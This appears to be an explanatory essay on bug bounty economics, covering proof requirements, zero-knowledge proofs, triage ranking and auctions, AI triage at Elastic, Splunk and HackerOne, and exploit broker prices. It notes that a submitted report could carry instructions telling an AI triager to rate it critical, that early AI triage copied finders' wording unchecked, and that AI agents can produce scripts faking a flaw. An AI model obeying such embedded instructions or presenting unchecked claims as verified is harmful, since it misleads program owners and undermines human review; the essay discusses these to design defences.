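In the middle column, the program gains $64,000 a month, and two engineers can check every report, whereas three could check only 640 before. A failed replay costs $10, so a report is worth replaying if it has more than a 0.2 percent chance of being valid. The automated pipeline that sends 1,000 reports, each with a 0.2 percent chance, would cost the owner about $1,000, compared with $81,000 without replay.

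The program gains only if honest finders keep reporting. If the new rule stopped 15 of the 50 valid reports, the program would lose more than it saved. These figures also leave out the cost of building the replay system. The computing costs little, since the software in DARPA's competition took between 16 seconds and about eight minutes to build. But the network tool Wireshark filled about a terabyte of disk space once compiled, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that it crashed two of the competing systems.

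### Proofs that imitate a flaw

AI tools can write the demonstration as easily as the report. Zheng and colleagues note that many AI-generated reports look convincing but contain fabricated evidence. The Eclipse Foundation, which supports open-source projects, warns in *The Vulnerability Report Is Dead. Long Live the Prompt!* that a report can include a demonstration that seems persuasive only at first glance.

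The sender may not know that the demonstration is false. Someone who asks an AI agent to prove a flaw might receive a script that copies a function out of the software, calls it with data that the rest of the software would have blocked, and reports success. The sender can be misled because the script runs and the function does fail. Ethereum's ban on using unit tests alone as proof is aimed at this kind of demonstration.

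The Eclipse Foundation wants finders to disclose which AI model they used, the instructions they gave it, the tools it could use, the version of the code and the number of attempts. It also asks whether anyone verified the finding independently of the model's reasoning. These details could help a maintainer decide which reports to read first, since a result from a focused search is more promising than one from a request for anything that looks alarming. But a sender can make up the instructions as easily as the report, and running the same instructions again may give a different answer. Testing the reported flaw on the owner's copy of the software avoids both problems.

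### Proofs of things that don't matter

A genuine demonstration can also show something that isn't a vulnerability. GitHub often receives accurate reports that code runs on a user's computer after the user downloads a malicious project and opens it with Git, the tool that tracks changes to code. Git is designed to work this way, and GitHub considers the user responsible for choosing which projects to trust. GitHub takes the same view when someone gives an AI tool a document with hidden instructions. Replaying these demonstrations automatically wouldn't screen them out, because they succeed every time.

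Zheng and colleagues' study suggests that many rejections are of this kind, though it can't show how many. They collected 9,942 HackerOne reports from 316 programs, of which triagers had accepted 8,542 and rejected 1,400, or 14 percent. According to HackerOne, about 75 percent of reports fail, so published reports are clearly not typical.

Zheng and colleagues then sorted the reasons for rejection, but only for reports of flaws that reveal information, the most common type. They found 12 reasons why triage had labeled some of these reports informative. Only one covers false alarms and problems that nobody could reproduce. The others include files that the owner had deliberately made public, harmless version numbers, test passwords, faults in another company's service and accepted design choices. Reports rejected for most of these other reasons would still pass a proof requirement. The researchers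 don't count how often each reason applied.

They also found that GPT-5 caught only 28 percent of the invalid reports when it read the text alone. On reports of revealed information, giving it similar past reports and the reasons they were rejected raised the share it caught from 29 to 86 percent. Knowing what an owner doesn't count as a flaw seems to have helped a great deal with this group of reports.

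Nearly identical proofs can receive different verdicts. Zheng and colleagues compared two reports with similar demonstrations of clickjacking, in which an attacker hides a web page under another so that a visitor clicks on it unknowingly. One program rewarded a finder who had 8,342 reputation points, while another told a finder who had 44 that the flaw had too little effect. Across 259 pairs of similar reports with different outcomes, the finder with the better reputation got the better result in 60 percent and the worse result in 25 percent. This could be bias, but the two clickjacking reports went to different programs, and the same trick can do more harm on one website than another.

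Owners can prevent some of these disputes by listing in advance the effects they will pay for and asking for proof of one of them. For the shop, these might include reading another customer's data, changing an order and taking over an account. However, Martin, writing on the blog of the bug-finding product Xint, argues that proof removes fake reports but doesn't help when real flaws are reported faster than owners can fix them. In June 2026, curl announced that it would take no security reports in July so that its maintainers could rest.

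### Extra work for honest finders

Honest finders also have to spend time on proofs. Suppose a careful finder in the example program needs two hours, worth $240, to set up and run a proof for each candidate, and 20 percent of candidates are real. At a $2,000 bounty, the finder's expected profit per candidate falls from $398 to about $160. At any bounty below $1,200, the finder would expect to lose money. The work is also wasted if someone else has already reported the flaw.

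An owner can reduce this cost by publishing a ready-made test copy of its software. A copy that takes an engineer 40 hours to build costs $4,800. In the example program, it would pay for itself if it led to two more valid reports.

### Flaws that nobody can safely demonstrate

Some proofs would themselves be attacks. The security company GitGuardian searches public code for passwords and keys that people have published by accident. These include private keys for the certificates that browsers use to confirm that a website is genuine. Anyone with such a key could impersonate the site.

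GitGuardian's *Your secrets need a VDP, not just a bug bounty* describes the company reporting leaked certificate keys to their owners, in some cases through bounty platforms. Every triager on those platforms asked for a demonstration that the leak could be exploited. GitGuardian could have provided one only by decrypting real traffic or posing as a live service, which might have been illegal. Triagers closed most of the reports as informative, and none of the certificates was revoked as a result. The company later asked the certificates' issuers to revoke them. GitGuardian's *GhostAction Crosses Paths With PolinRider* reports that the company and Google matched about a million leaked keys to 140,000 certificates and found 2,622 still valid in September 2025.

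The triagers could have tested these keys without an attack. A certificate contains a public key that matches only one private key, so a short calculation shows whether a leaked key belongs to it. They needed to know only that the key matched and the certificate was still valid, because what an attacker could do with the key was already clear.

Finders who try to prove more than that take a serious risk. Leon and Ayrey of Truffle Security warn that a wrong move with a leaked key can lead to prison. They point to two people who used a key to download the ride company Uber's backups and were convicted even though Uber had paid them a bounty. Those two also demanded $100,000 and kept a copy of the data after being told to delete it, so their conviction doesn't show that careful finders face the same danger. But a finder who is asked for proof may not know what the law allows.

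GitGuardian suggests that owners accept leaked keys and require finders to say where they found them, which would discourage people from buying stolen keys. More generally, an owner can name a suitable proof for each type of flaw, as the Ethereum Foundation does for compilers. The owner can also let finders ask an engineer to run any test that could do harm.

### Keeping working exploits secret

An owner that requires proof collects working exploits for flaws it has not yet fixed. An outsider could steal them by breaking into an inbox, and an employee could leak them, as zkoranges warns in *zkPoEX*. The risk grows with the backlog. A company whose backlog grows by 57 valid reports a month, as in the example based on HackerOne's data, would hold 684 working exploits after a year.

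The Ethereum Foundation encrypts reports on the sender's computer before delivery. An owner could also delete each exploit after a successful replay and keep only what its engineers need to write the fix.

Under the rules of Google's kernelCTF program, a finder who exploits an unpatched kernel flaw first sends only the captured flag and a hash of the exploit. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The finder reports the flaw to the kernel's maintainers within seven days and gives Google the details after a patch exists. Google recommends publishing the exploit 30 days after the flaw becomes public. The hash lets Google confirm that this is the same exploit the finder had at the start, and the early submission protects the finder's claim if someone else sends an exploit for the flaw after the patch.

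An ordinary owner writes its own fixes, so it has to learn about the flaw before a patch exists. It could still let the finder keep the full exploit at first, asking only for the cause of the flaw and a captured code as proof that the exploit works.

### Proving an exploit without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing what makes it true. In a bug bounty, according to Augot's *Zero-knowledge proofs of software vulnerabilities*, the statement is that the researcher knows a flaw in a particular piece of software and what its effects are. This addresses Miller's problem of convincing a buyer without giving the exploit away.

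The finder and the owner first agree on an exact version of the software and on what counts as breaking it, such as writing outside reserved memory. The finder then runs the software on an input they keep secret, while another program turns the steps of the run into a large set of equations and uses them to produce a file that the owner can check. If the file passes, the finder almost certainly knows an input that breaks the software, but the owner doesn't learn what the input is.

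The security company Trail of Bits announced a four-year, DARPA-funded project on such proofs in *Reinventing Vulnerability Disclosure using Zero-knowledge Proofs* (2020). A tool called Cheesecloth has since produced them for real flaws in the encryption software OpenSSL (the Heartbleed flaw), the video software FFmpeg and the social network Scuttlebutt, according to a summary on the blog dybilar. RISC Zero's *Revolutionizing DeFi Security* describes a simpler demonstration, in which a financial program on Ethereum pays someone before recording the payment, so the recipient can collect repeatedly.

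These proofs take far more computing than running the exploit, because the finder has to account for the steps of the run in equations. Long runs need special methods. Cheesecloth's longest example, a flaw that makes OpenSSL hang, covers ten trillion processor cycles. The finder's time may cost more than the computing. If adapting the software to the proof system took eight hours at $120 an hour, the work would cost the finder $960 of a $2,000 bounty and save the owner at most $90 on checking.

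The proof system may itself have flaws. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) describes six systems that would accept proofs of false statements. A sound system tests each claim with random questions that depend on the claim. These six didn't always include the claim when generating the questions, so a cheater could see the questions first and then choose a false claim that fit the answers. HackenProof's *Circuit Breaker* describes how a missing rule let RISC Zero's system accept impossible results. An owner who relies only on such a proof could pay for an exploit that doesn't exist.

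A zero-knowledge proof still reveals to the owner which software is affected and how, the kind of hint that Miller warned could give a flaw away. The owner also can't tell from the proof whether someone else has already reported the flaw, because that depends on the details the proof conceals.

For most programs, Google's flag and hash give similar assurance to a zero-knowledge proof at almost no cost. The flag shows that the finder could break into the target, and the hash commits them to a particular exploit without revealing how it works. This method requires a target that the finder can safely attack, run by someone both sides trust. Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful where those conditions don't hold, such as when a flaw threatens money in a public financial program and the finder doesn't trust its developers.

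## Deciding which reports to check first, including by auction

A program with deposits, submission caps and proof requirements can still receive more reports than its staff can check. The owner then has to decide which to check first and which to leave unchecked.

### Why first come, first served rewards volume

If engineers check reports in the order they arrive, each sender's share of the engineers' time equals their share of the reports. In the example program, three engineers can check 640 of the 1,000 reports that arrive each month. Careful finders send 200 of the 1,000, so the engineers check about 128 of theirs. If the automated pipeline adds another 1,000 reports, at a cost of $2,000, it takes up half of the engineers' time and the number checked from careful finders falls to 64.

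The queue also grows by 360 reports a month, because 1,000 arrive and 640 leave. After six months, 2,160 reports are waiting, and a new one takes more than three months to reach an engineer. Because only the first valid report earns the bounty, finders can gain by sending a thin report early to claim a place and working out the details later. In March 2026 Bugcrowd introduced rules against "squatting" on newly launched programs, presumably to stop this.

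When there isn't time to check everything, the owner gains most by ranking reports by their expected value per minute of checking. If checking takes *t* minutes, that is:

*p* × *G* / *t*

Suppose three reports are waiting.

| Report | Chance it is valid (*p*) | Owner's gain if valid (*G*) | Minutes to check (*t*) | Expected gain per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A newcomer claims to have taken over the server | 5% | $50,000 | 180 | $14 |
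| A proven finder reports a medium flaw | 60% | $4,500 | 45 | $60 |
| A finder reports the invoice flaw and quotes the code from a test account | 95% | $900 | 10 | $86 |

An engineer with one hour can check the invoice flaw and the medium flaw, for an expected gain of $3,555. An engineer who starts with the takeover claim, because it arrived first or sounds worst, won't finish within the hour. The claim is still worth checking later, since its expected gain is $14 a minute and an engineer costs $2 a minute.

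The ranking changes if the engineer will check all three reports that day. The order then matters only because of what attackers might do in the meantime, so the possible server takeover should go first.

The owner can estimate *p* from the finder's record, the kind of flaw and the proof. The owner shouldn't take *G* from the severity the finder claims, because finders could then move their reports up the queue by exaggerating. HackerOne's Smart Routing assigns reports according to their severity, the finder's record and the analysts' skills. Lee reports that HackerOne validated 92 percent of new critical reports within 24 hours in October 2026, when monthly volume was close to its record.

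A strict ranking could leave newcomers' reports at the bottom forever. The owner could reserve a tenth of its checks for low-ranked reports chosen at random. In the example program, that would be 64 reports a month, each with a 1.25 percent chance of describing a real flaw. Checking them would cost about $2,200 more than it gained, but the owner would learn whether its ranking was missing real flaws, and some newcomers could build a record.

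### How AI triage works now

Elastic's system, which the company described in August 2026, starts with the reports that HackerOne's AI has let through. Anthropic's model Claude checks each one in eight stages. It identifies what the finder claims and decides whether the behavior is a flaw or an intended feature. It then considers who could realistically carry out the attack and whether they would gain anything they don't already have. For example, an administrator who can read every file gains nothing from a flaw that reveals one. Elastic also gives the model the share of past reports it accepted for each kind of flaw, so that the model looks for stronger evidence when the share is low.

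A separate run of the model then writes its own assessment of the report before seeing the original analysis. If the two fundamentally disagree, the report goes to an engineer. Elastic added this step partly because, in more than 30 percent of analyses, early versions of the system adopted the finder's wording without checking it.

For about 40 percent of the reports that pass the analysis, the system also tries the finder's steps on a temporary copy of Elastic's software. Roughly half of these attempts confirm the flaw. Many of the others fail because the finder tested an old version. Each attempt costs $0.80 to $4.90, compared with $0.50 to $1.15 for the analysis.

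Because strangers write the reports, one could contain instructions telling the AI to rate it critical. Elastic therefore gives the AI no way to post on HackerOne, and an engineer makes every final decision.

On 764 past reports, the system's verdicts matched the engineers' 85 percent of the time. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the reports were valid. If 15 percent were, a system that rejected everything would also score 85 percent.

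Elastic says that in an earlier test on 300 reports, the AI's verdicts matched the engineers' on 84 percent after five rounds of corrections. Engineers had accepted 68 percent of the reports the AI accepted. If 75 of the 300 were valid, these figures imply that the AI missed 24 of them, almost a third. If 90 were valid, it missed about 11. Elastic plans to publish the system's accuracy on new reports once it has enough data.

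In *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*, Nitu describes a similar system at Splunk, which makes software for searching and monitoring data. Triage by hand could take two or three hours per report, and the AI was up to 20 times faster, which would mean six to nine minutes at best. Splunk's manual times are longer than Elastic's, perhaps because its triage includes tracing the cause and looking for related flaws.

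Nitu declines to give an accuracy figure and argues that "99% confidence" means nothing unless someone states which reports they tested and how they counted errors. Splunk's rules instead make it hard for the AI to dismiss a report. To call a report a duplicate, for example, the AI needs evidence that it has the same cause as another report and affects the same operation. If the evidence is missing or contradictory, the AI doesn't post a verdict. Otherwise it posts its verdict on Splunk's internal ticket with the evidence and any gaps in it, because a person who sees only the label "false positive" may approve it without thinking.

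HackerOne has gone further and lets its AI agents close reports. Lee says it did this in stages, and only after tests showed the agents were more accurate than its existing baseline, but doesn't publish the error rates. Anthropic's *HackerOne’s Hai accelerates vulnerability validation by 75% with Claude* puts the time to validate a report at five minutes, down from 20, but Anthropic sells the model that HackerOne uses. By October 2026, HackerOne was processing about 2.4 times as many reports as a year earlier. It had also hired more analysts, so the increase can't be due to the agents alone.

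| System | Time or cost | Accuracy | Who closes a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic | About $2 a report | 85% agreement with engineers on 764 past reports | An engineer |
| Splunk | Up to 20 times faster than two to three hours | No figure | A person can change the AI's verdict |
| HackerOne | 5 minutes, down from 20 | At least as accurate as analysts on simple verdicts; no figures | AI agents, for clear cases |

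XBOW's AI tool reported 285 flaws and reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads XBOW, credits this success to confirming findings with fixed tests rather than a language model, according to NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*.

### What a wrongly closed critical report costs

Suppose an AI system closes 700 of the example program's 1,000 monthly reports without anyone reading them. It costs $2,000 to run and saves $63,000 of engineers' time. If it wrongly closes five of the 50 valid reports, the owner loses $22,500 but is still $38,500 ahead. But if the system also closes a report of a critical flaw that would have saved the owner $200,000, the loss exceeds five months of those net savings.

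The AI should therefore be much surer that a report is invalid before closing it if the report describes a possible critical flaw. In the example program, the AI can close an ordinary report if the chance that it is valid is below 2 percent, but it can close a report that could save $200,000 only if that chance is below 1 in 2,200.

An owner can't easily find out whether an AI system is that reliable. If engineers recheck 100 closed reports and find no valid ones, the owner can be 95 percent confident only that the error rate is below about 3 percent. Showing that it is below 1 in 2,200 would take about 6,600 rechecks and cost nearly $600,000. It is much cheaper to let the AI close only reports that would be minor even if true, and to have an engineer look at anything that could be critical.

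### Whether cheaper checking ends the shortage

If an AI check cost $2 and was always right, a report in the example program would be worth checking when it had more than a 0.04 percent chance of being valid. Finders send reports only when that chance is above 0.1 percent, so every report they sent would be worth checking, and the owner wouldn't need deposits, fees or an auction.

With current systems, a person usually still reviews the result. If that takes ten minutes, each report costs $22 to check and the owner's threshold is about 0.5 percent, which is much better than 2 percent but still above the finders' threshold. AI also reduces the finders' costs. If a finder can produce a report for ten cents, it is worth sending with only a 0.005 percent chance of being valid, which is below the owner's threshold even with the perfect $2 check.

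People also have to settle questions that no test can answer, such as whether the owner considers a behavior a flaw. Making that judgment was most of the work when curl's maintainers reviewed the reports from Anthropic's scanner. At Splunk, people also set the rules, decide bounties, talk to finders and take responsibility for high-risk decisions.

Faster checking would also send more flaws to the engineers who write fixes. HackerOne (2026) found that its customers were fixing critical flaws 61 percent faster than two years earlier, yet their backlog of valid, unresolved findings had grown by 131 percent. According to CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, HackerOne suspended new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, which paid for flaws in open-source software. The reports, some of them genuine, had overwhelmed both the people checking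 them and the people fixing the flaws.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organizations access to its strongest security models. By October 2026 the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). If each flaw took one engineer a day to fix, fixing them all would keep about 560 engineers busy for a year.

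### Selling the checking time

While checking time is still scarce, the owner could let finders bid for it in a triage auction. The owner announces how many reports it will check, and each finder bids for one of those slots. The highest bidders win and each pay the highest losing bid, while the losers pay nothing. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (Srinivasan and Morgenstern, 2021) proposes the same rule for deciding which papers a conference reviews.

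Suppose five finders each have a report that would earn a $2,000 bounty if valid, and the owner can check two. The payment could work like a fee, which the owner always keeps, or like a deposit, which the owner keeps only if the report proves invalid. With a fee, a slot is worth *p* × *B* to the finder. With a deposit, a finder breaks even when the expected bounty equals the expected loss, which gives a bid of:

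*p* × *B* / (1 − *p*)

| Chance the report is valid | Bid if the owner always keeps the payment | Bid if the owner keeps it only when the report is invalid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $1,800 | $18,000 | Checked |
| 60% | $1,200 | $3,000 | Checked |
| 30% | $600 | $857 | Sets the price |
| 5% | $100 | $105 | Not checked |
| 1% | $20 | $20 | Not checked |

Both versions of the auction select the reports with 90 and 60 percent chances of being valid. Each winner pays a $600 fee in one version and risks losing an $857 deposit in the other. The owner finds 1.5 valid reports on average, compared with 0.74 if it checked two at random.

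Good finders do better with the deposit than with the fee. The finder with the 90 percent chance expects to keep $1,714 with the deposit and $1,200 with the fee. For the finder with the 60 percent chance, the amounts are $857 and $600.

A finder does best by bidding their break-even price, because the bid decides whether they win but not how much they pay. In the fee version, if the finder whose slot is worth $1,200 bids $1,000 and the price turns out to be $1,100, they miss a chance to gain $100. If they bid $1,400 and the price is $1,300, they win and lose $100 on average. Either bid changes the result only when the price falls between that bid and $1,200. If winners paid their own bids, everyone would bid less than the slot was worth and try to guess what the others would offer.

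The auction also adjusts the charge to the owner's workload. A fixed deposit has to be reset whenever the bounty or the backlog changes, but an auction price rises when submitters of good reports compete for few slots and falls when there is less competition.

But when slots are plentiful, the price can fall too low. In the example program, an auction for 640 slots would give 200 to careful finders and 440 to reports with a 1.25 percent chance, at $25 each. The owner would gain $81 from each of those 440 reports, including the fee, but pay $90 to check it. So the owner should set a minimum bid, such as the $38 that matched the two thresholds when every report carried a fee.

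A high price is a sign that the owner should check more reports. With the five reports, a third slot costs $90 of an engineer's time and brings an expected gain of $1,350 from the report with a 30 percent chance. But adding the slot would also cut the price from $600 to $100 and the owner's fee income from $1,200 to $300, so the owner's expected net gain would be only $360 instead of $1,260. If the platform or a charity kept the fees, the owner would not have this reason to keep slots scarce.

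### What can go wrong in a triage auction

Bids reflect what finders believe about their reports, and some of those beliefs are wrong. Suppose the finder whose report has a 1 percent chance of being valid thinks the chance is 95 percent. In the fee version, they bid $1,900 and win, which pushes out the report with a 60 percent chance and raises the price to $1,200. The owner now expects 0.91 valid reports instead of 1.5. Overconfidence raises bids even more in the deposit version, where a finder who is 95 percent sure bids $38,000, more than twice as much as one who is 90 percent sure.

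Srinivasan and Morgenstern cite evidence that this could be a problem. In 2021, authors who submitted papers to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, systematically overestimated their chances of acceptance. Those authors had no money at stake, so finders who could lose $1,200 might judge more carefully.

An auction also excludes people who can't afford to bid. A student with $100 to spare would lose to the finder whose report has a 30 percent chance of being valid, even if the student's report had a 60 percent chance. Letting bidders pay out of the bounty wouldn't work, because people who sent worthless reports would then never pay.

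Srinivasan and Morgenstern propose that researchers bid with credits earned by reviewing other people's papers, instead of money. Newcomers would start with some credits, and a senior colleague could sponsor a bid. A bounty platform could similarly give each newcomer with a verified identity a few credits and add more for every valid report. Srinivasan and Morgenstern also consider letting people buy and sell credits, but this would again give an advantage to people with more money.

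Bids also depend on the bounty rather than the harm the flaw could do. Suppose one report has a 90 percent chance of describing a medium flaw worth $2,000 to the finder, and another has a 10 percent chance of describing a critical flaw worth $10,000. In the fee version, the bids are $1,800 and $1,000, so the medium-flaw report is checked first. But if learning of the critical flaw would save the owner $200,000, checking that report has an expected value of $20,000, compared with $4,050 for the medium-flaw report. A customer who only wanted to warn the owner would bid nothing. The owner could give more weight to bids for severe flaws, but then finders would exaggerate severity to get a slot.

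Collusion can make the auction much cheaper for the winners. If the finder with the 30 percent chance agreed not to bid, the price in the fee version would fall from $600 to $100, saving the two winners $500 each. The third finder would have lost anyway, so a small payment would be enough to persuade them to stay out. For his own bug auctions, Ozment recommends keeping the number of participants secret, so that no group can be sure it includes everyone.

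One finder with several reports can do the same thing alone. If one person held the reports with 60 and 30 percent chances, their losing bid on the second would set the price they paid for the first, and they could save $500 by withdrawing it. Srinivasan and Morgenstern propose ignoring a bidder's own losing bids when setting that bidder's price, though they doubt it would matter at a conference where the slots far outnumber any author's papers. It would matter a great deal in an auction for a few slots.

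The owner can also cheat by entering a fake bid. With a bid of $1,199, it could nearly double the price in the fee version and still sell both slots. The platform should therefore collect the bids and hide them from the owner until the auction closes.

Collecting bids takes time, which is dangerous if attackers are already using the flaw. In a weekly auction, a report waits three and a half days on average before anyone reads it, and longer if it loses. Reports of possible critical flaws would need a separate route, such as allowing each verified person one emergency report.

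A report that loses the auction is a problem even when nobody is using the flaw yet. The owner has chosen not to read a warning that has, say, a 30 percent chance of being true, and will find that hard to explain to its customers if attackers later use the flaw. The owner could reduce this risk by having an AI system read every losing report for about $2 each.

### Earlier auctions of flaws and of peer reviews

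People have tried to auction flaws rather than the time to check them. The Register (2005) reported that someone called "fearwall" had tried to sell information about a Microsoft Excel flaw and argued that public auctions would make software more secure. Security researcher Greg Hoglund had planned an auction site called zerobay.com two years earlier, but dropped it a few days before launch because he worried about liability.

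In 2007 the company WabiSabiLabi opened a site for auctioning vulnerabilities. It promised to vet buyers, but its strategic director said legal liability and disclosure were matters for the buyer and seller. ESJ's *paying for vulnerabilities a disquieting trend* (2007) compared the site to one auctioning dogs trained to fight.

In Ozment's 2004 design, which builds on Schechter's rising reward, the software's owner is the only buyer. The reward rises until someone submits a report, then returns to its starting level. In his example, it rises from $100 to $436 over two weeks without a report.

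Ozment considered sealed bids but rejected them because of the delay. A finder could sell the flaw to criminals, who could use it until the auction closed. When a reward is always on offer, anyone who learns of a flaw on the black market can report it immediately and collect the money.

This auction sets the price of a valid flaw, but the owner still has to check every claim, and a rising reward attracts weaker claims. If a report costs $2 to send, it is worth sending at a 2 percent chance of earning a $100 reward, but at less than a 0.5 percent chance when the reward is $436. Ozment describes two safeguards from Schechter's original scheme. Every report has to include a program that exploits the flaw, and the organizer may charge finders the cost of processing a report. Ozment also wanted a trusted third party to verify reports and hold the reward money, so that the owner couldn't accept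 a report and refuse to pay.

Srinivasan and Morgenstern's proposal is closer to a triage auction because it sells reviewers' attention. A conference announces how many papers its available reviewers can handle. Authors bid credits to have their papers reviewed, and the credits go to the reviewers. Since nobody can test whether a review is right, each reviewer also predicts a colleague's scores, and the credits a reviewer receives depend partly on how accurate those predictions are.

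A bounty program wouldn't need the prediction game, because an engineer can usually test whether a flaw is real. But it would have more trouble creating credits. Credits can circulate among researchers because they both write and review papers, whereas finders don't normally check each other's reports. Having them do this would reveal unrepaired flaws to people who might use or sell them. Turning away a report could also leave people exposed to a real flaw, a danger that conferences don't face when they turn away papers.

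No bug bounty program appears to have run a triage auction. The peer-review auction is also only a proposal, and Srinivasan and Morgenstern write that experiments are needed to show whether it works. The closest practices in use are Cantina's deposits, which each program sets in advance, and the faster triage that platforms give to finders with good records.

Before charging anyone, an owner could test the most doubtful assumption, which is that finders can judge their own reports. It could ask on the submission form how likely the report is to be valid, then compare the answers with the verdicts. If only 10 percent of the reports that finders rated at 60 percent turned out to be valid, an auction would probably give many of its slots to invalid reports. Finders might answer more carefully with money at stake, so the owner would still need to run a small trial with real bids.

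## What exploit brokers pay

A finder who dislikes a program's deposits, caps or proof requirements can look for another buyer. For a few kinds of flaw, the best alternative is a gray-market broker. Brokers have advertised as much as $20 million for one phone exploit, but no public record shows a finder receiving close to that much. An owner who wants to know what its bounties compete with has to find out which published prices anyone has paid and what the money covered.

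### Telling a sale from an advertisement

*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) lists about 150 prices with the publisher of each, and ranks the prices by strength of evidence. AI research agents compiled much of the collection, so the original publisher of a price deserves more trust than the collection.

Court records and leaked contracts are the strongest evidence because they show actual payments. In a case announced by the US Department of Justice, Peter Williams, a general manager at a US defense contractor, stole eight exploits from the company and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker, for $1.3 million, an average of $162,500 each. In 2015 a hacker published the e-mails of Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold surveillance software to governments. The researcher Vlad Tsyrklevich found in them that the company had bargained with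 sellers and paid $95,000 for a Windows exploit, 37 percent below the asking price of $150,000, and $80,500 for an Adobe Reader exploit, 20 percent below the list price of $100,000.

Journalism with named sources is the next strongest evidence. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that the FBI had paid the security company Azimuth $900,000 in 2016 to open a locked iPhone 5C. The article identified the buyer, the seller and the phone, so others could confirm or dispute the report. A price that one outlet attributes to anonymous sources is weaker evidence.

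A broker's public offer is a maximum that also serves as free publicity, and the broker doesn't have to pay anything until it accepts an exploit. Operation Zero raised its top offer from $200,000 to $20 million in September 2023. The compilers calculate that $20 million was 124 times the average it paid Williams per exploit. But the offer was for complete control of a phone without any action by its user, and Williams's eight exploits may have been much more ordinary. He was also selling stolen exploits, which presumably made it harder for him to bargain. The compilers add that Operation Zero cut its offer to $2.5 million in August 2025, but the TechCrunch article they link to has a headline about a new startup offering $20 million.

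Asking prices on criminal forums are the weakest evidence, because the seller may have nothing to sell. Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026) describes a $200,000 listing for a supposedly new exploit for Microsoft's Exchange mail server, but the listing cites flaws that Microsoft patched in 2021. Fuentes and Lee filtered out sellers with poor reputations in *Old Vulnerabilities, New AI Era, Amplified Risk*, but they still warn that nobody can confirm an exploit works without buying it.

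The Russian security company BI.ZONE studied forum advertisements for zero-days from January to October 2026. Antipov (2026) reports in *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* that some deals closed in under six hours, which suggests that buyers trusted those sellers. Only a quarter of the advertisements claimed that the exploit worked on current versions. CNews (2026) reports in *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* that 77 percent of the flaws on offer never received a public description. Either those flaws are still secret and usable, or many of them never existed.

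### Offers, sales and bounties side by side

Zerodium published the first full price list in November 2015, offering $500,000 for a remote takeover of an iPhone. By September 2019 its top offer was $2.5 million, for Android. *Edge Under Siege*, from TrendAI, the part of Trend Micro that runs the Zero Day Initiative, labels Zerodium's last list as historical. ForkLog's *The zero-day market* reports that Zerodium lost its advantage because of richer buyers and faster updates from Apple and Google. Zerodium may still buy privately, but its old list is not a guide to current prices.

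The largest of those richer buyers is Crowdfense, a Dubai broker that sells to governments. In 2024 it announced a $30 million budget and a new price list. TrendAI found the list still public in April 2026, and ForkLog reports the same top offers for phones that year.

In the table, a "zero-click" exploit works without the victim doing anything, and "full control" means the exploit turns limited access to a machine into complete access. The last column shows what a finder could earn by reporting the flaw so the software's maker can fix it. For Microsoft and VMware products, the figures are payments from the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), including some prizes from Pwn2Own, ZDI's contest for attacks on fully patched devices.

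| Date | Target and price | Kind of price and first publisher | Payment when the maker learns of the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Linux exploit: $50,000 | Sale; the seller, Miller | No close match |
| 2014 | Windows, full control: $95,000 | Sale; leaked Hacking Team e-mails | $30,000–$90,000 at Pwn2Own, 2024 |
| 2016 | Locked iPhone 5C: $900,000 | Sale; The Washington Post, 2021 | None; Apple's public program began in 2020 |
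| January 2019 | iPhone, zero-click: $2 million | Offer; Zerodium | Apple: up to $2 million since 2025 |
| September 2019 | Android, zero-click: $2.5 million | Offer; Zerodium | Google: $605,000, its record in 2022 |
| 2022–2025 | Eight stolen exploits: $1.3 million in total | Sale; US Department of Justice | No close match |
| September 2023 | iPhone or Android, zero-click: up to $20 million | Offer; Operation Zero | Apple and Google, as above |
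| 2024, still listed in 2026 | iPhone, zero-click: $5–7 million | Offer; Crowdfense | Apple: up to $2 million, over $5 million with bonuses |
| 2024, still listed in 2026 | Android, zero-click: $5 million | Offer; Crowdfense | Google: $605,000, its record in 2022 |
| 2024, still listed in 2026 | Word or Excel: $500,000 | Offer; Crowdfense | ZDI: about $100,000 for Office |
| 2024, still listed in 2026 | Escape from a VMware virtual machine: $500,000 | Offer; Crowdfense | ZDI: $100,000–$150,000 |
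| 2024, still listed in 2026 | Linux, full control: $100,000 | Offer; Crowdfense | Google's kernelCTF: up to $133,337 |
| May 2026 | Outlook, zero-click: $100,000 | Asking price; forum seller | No close match |
| May 2026 | WordPress, no login needed: $105,000 | Asking price; forum seller | No close match |

TrendAI compares Crowdfense's offers with Pwn2Own prizes and finds the widest gap for phones. Crowdfense offers 20 to 40 times as much as the contest for phones, and two to five times as much for home routers. But TrendAI's router figures, prizes of $3,000 to $25,000 and a broker offer of $50,000, imply a gap of up to 17 times. Contest prizes are also a poor measure of what Apple pays. Crowdfense's iPhone offer is only 2.5 to 3.5 times Apple's top award, and for Linux the bounty is higher than the broker's offer.

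Apple's award is also a maximum. When Apple doubled it to $2 million in October 2025, the company had paid over $35 million to more than 800 researchers since 2020, an average of roughly $44,000 each. Awards can exceed $5 million with bonuses for flaws in test versions of Apple's software and for attacks that get past Lockdown Mode, an optional setting with stronger defenses, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026). Google's $605,000 is an amount it actually paid, so comparing it with a broker's maximum exaggerates the gap.

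Criminals don't consistently pay more than legal buyers either. Fuentes and Lee compared forum prices for n-days with what ZDI pays for zero-days. Forum sellers asked over $1 million for VMware exploits, far more than ZDI pays. For Microsoft Office exploits, both prices were about $100,000. For printer exploits, sellers asked $2,500, while ZDI pays $7,500 to $10,000.

### What the broker's money buys

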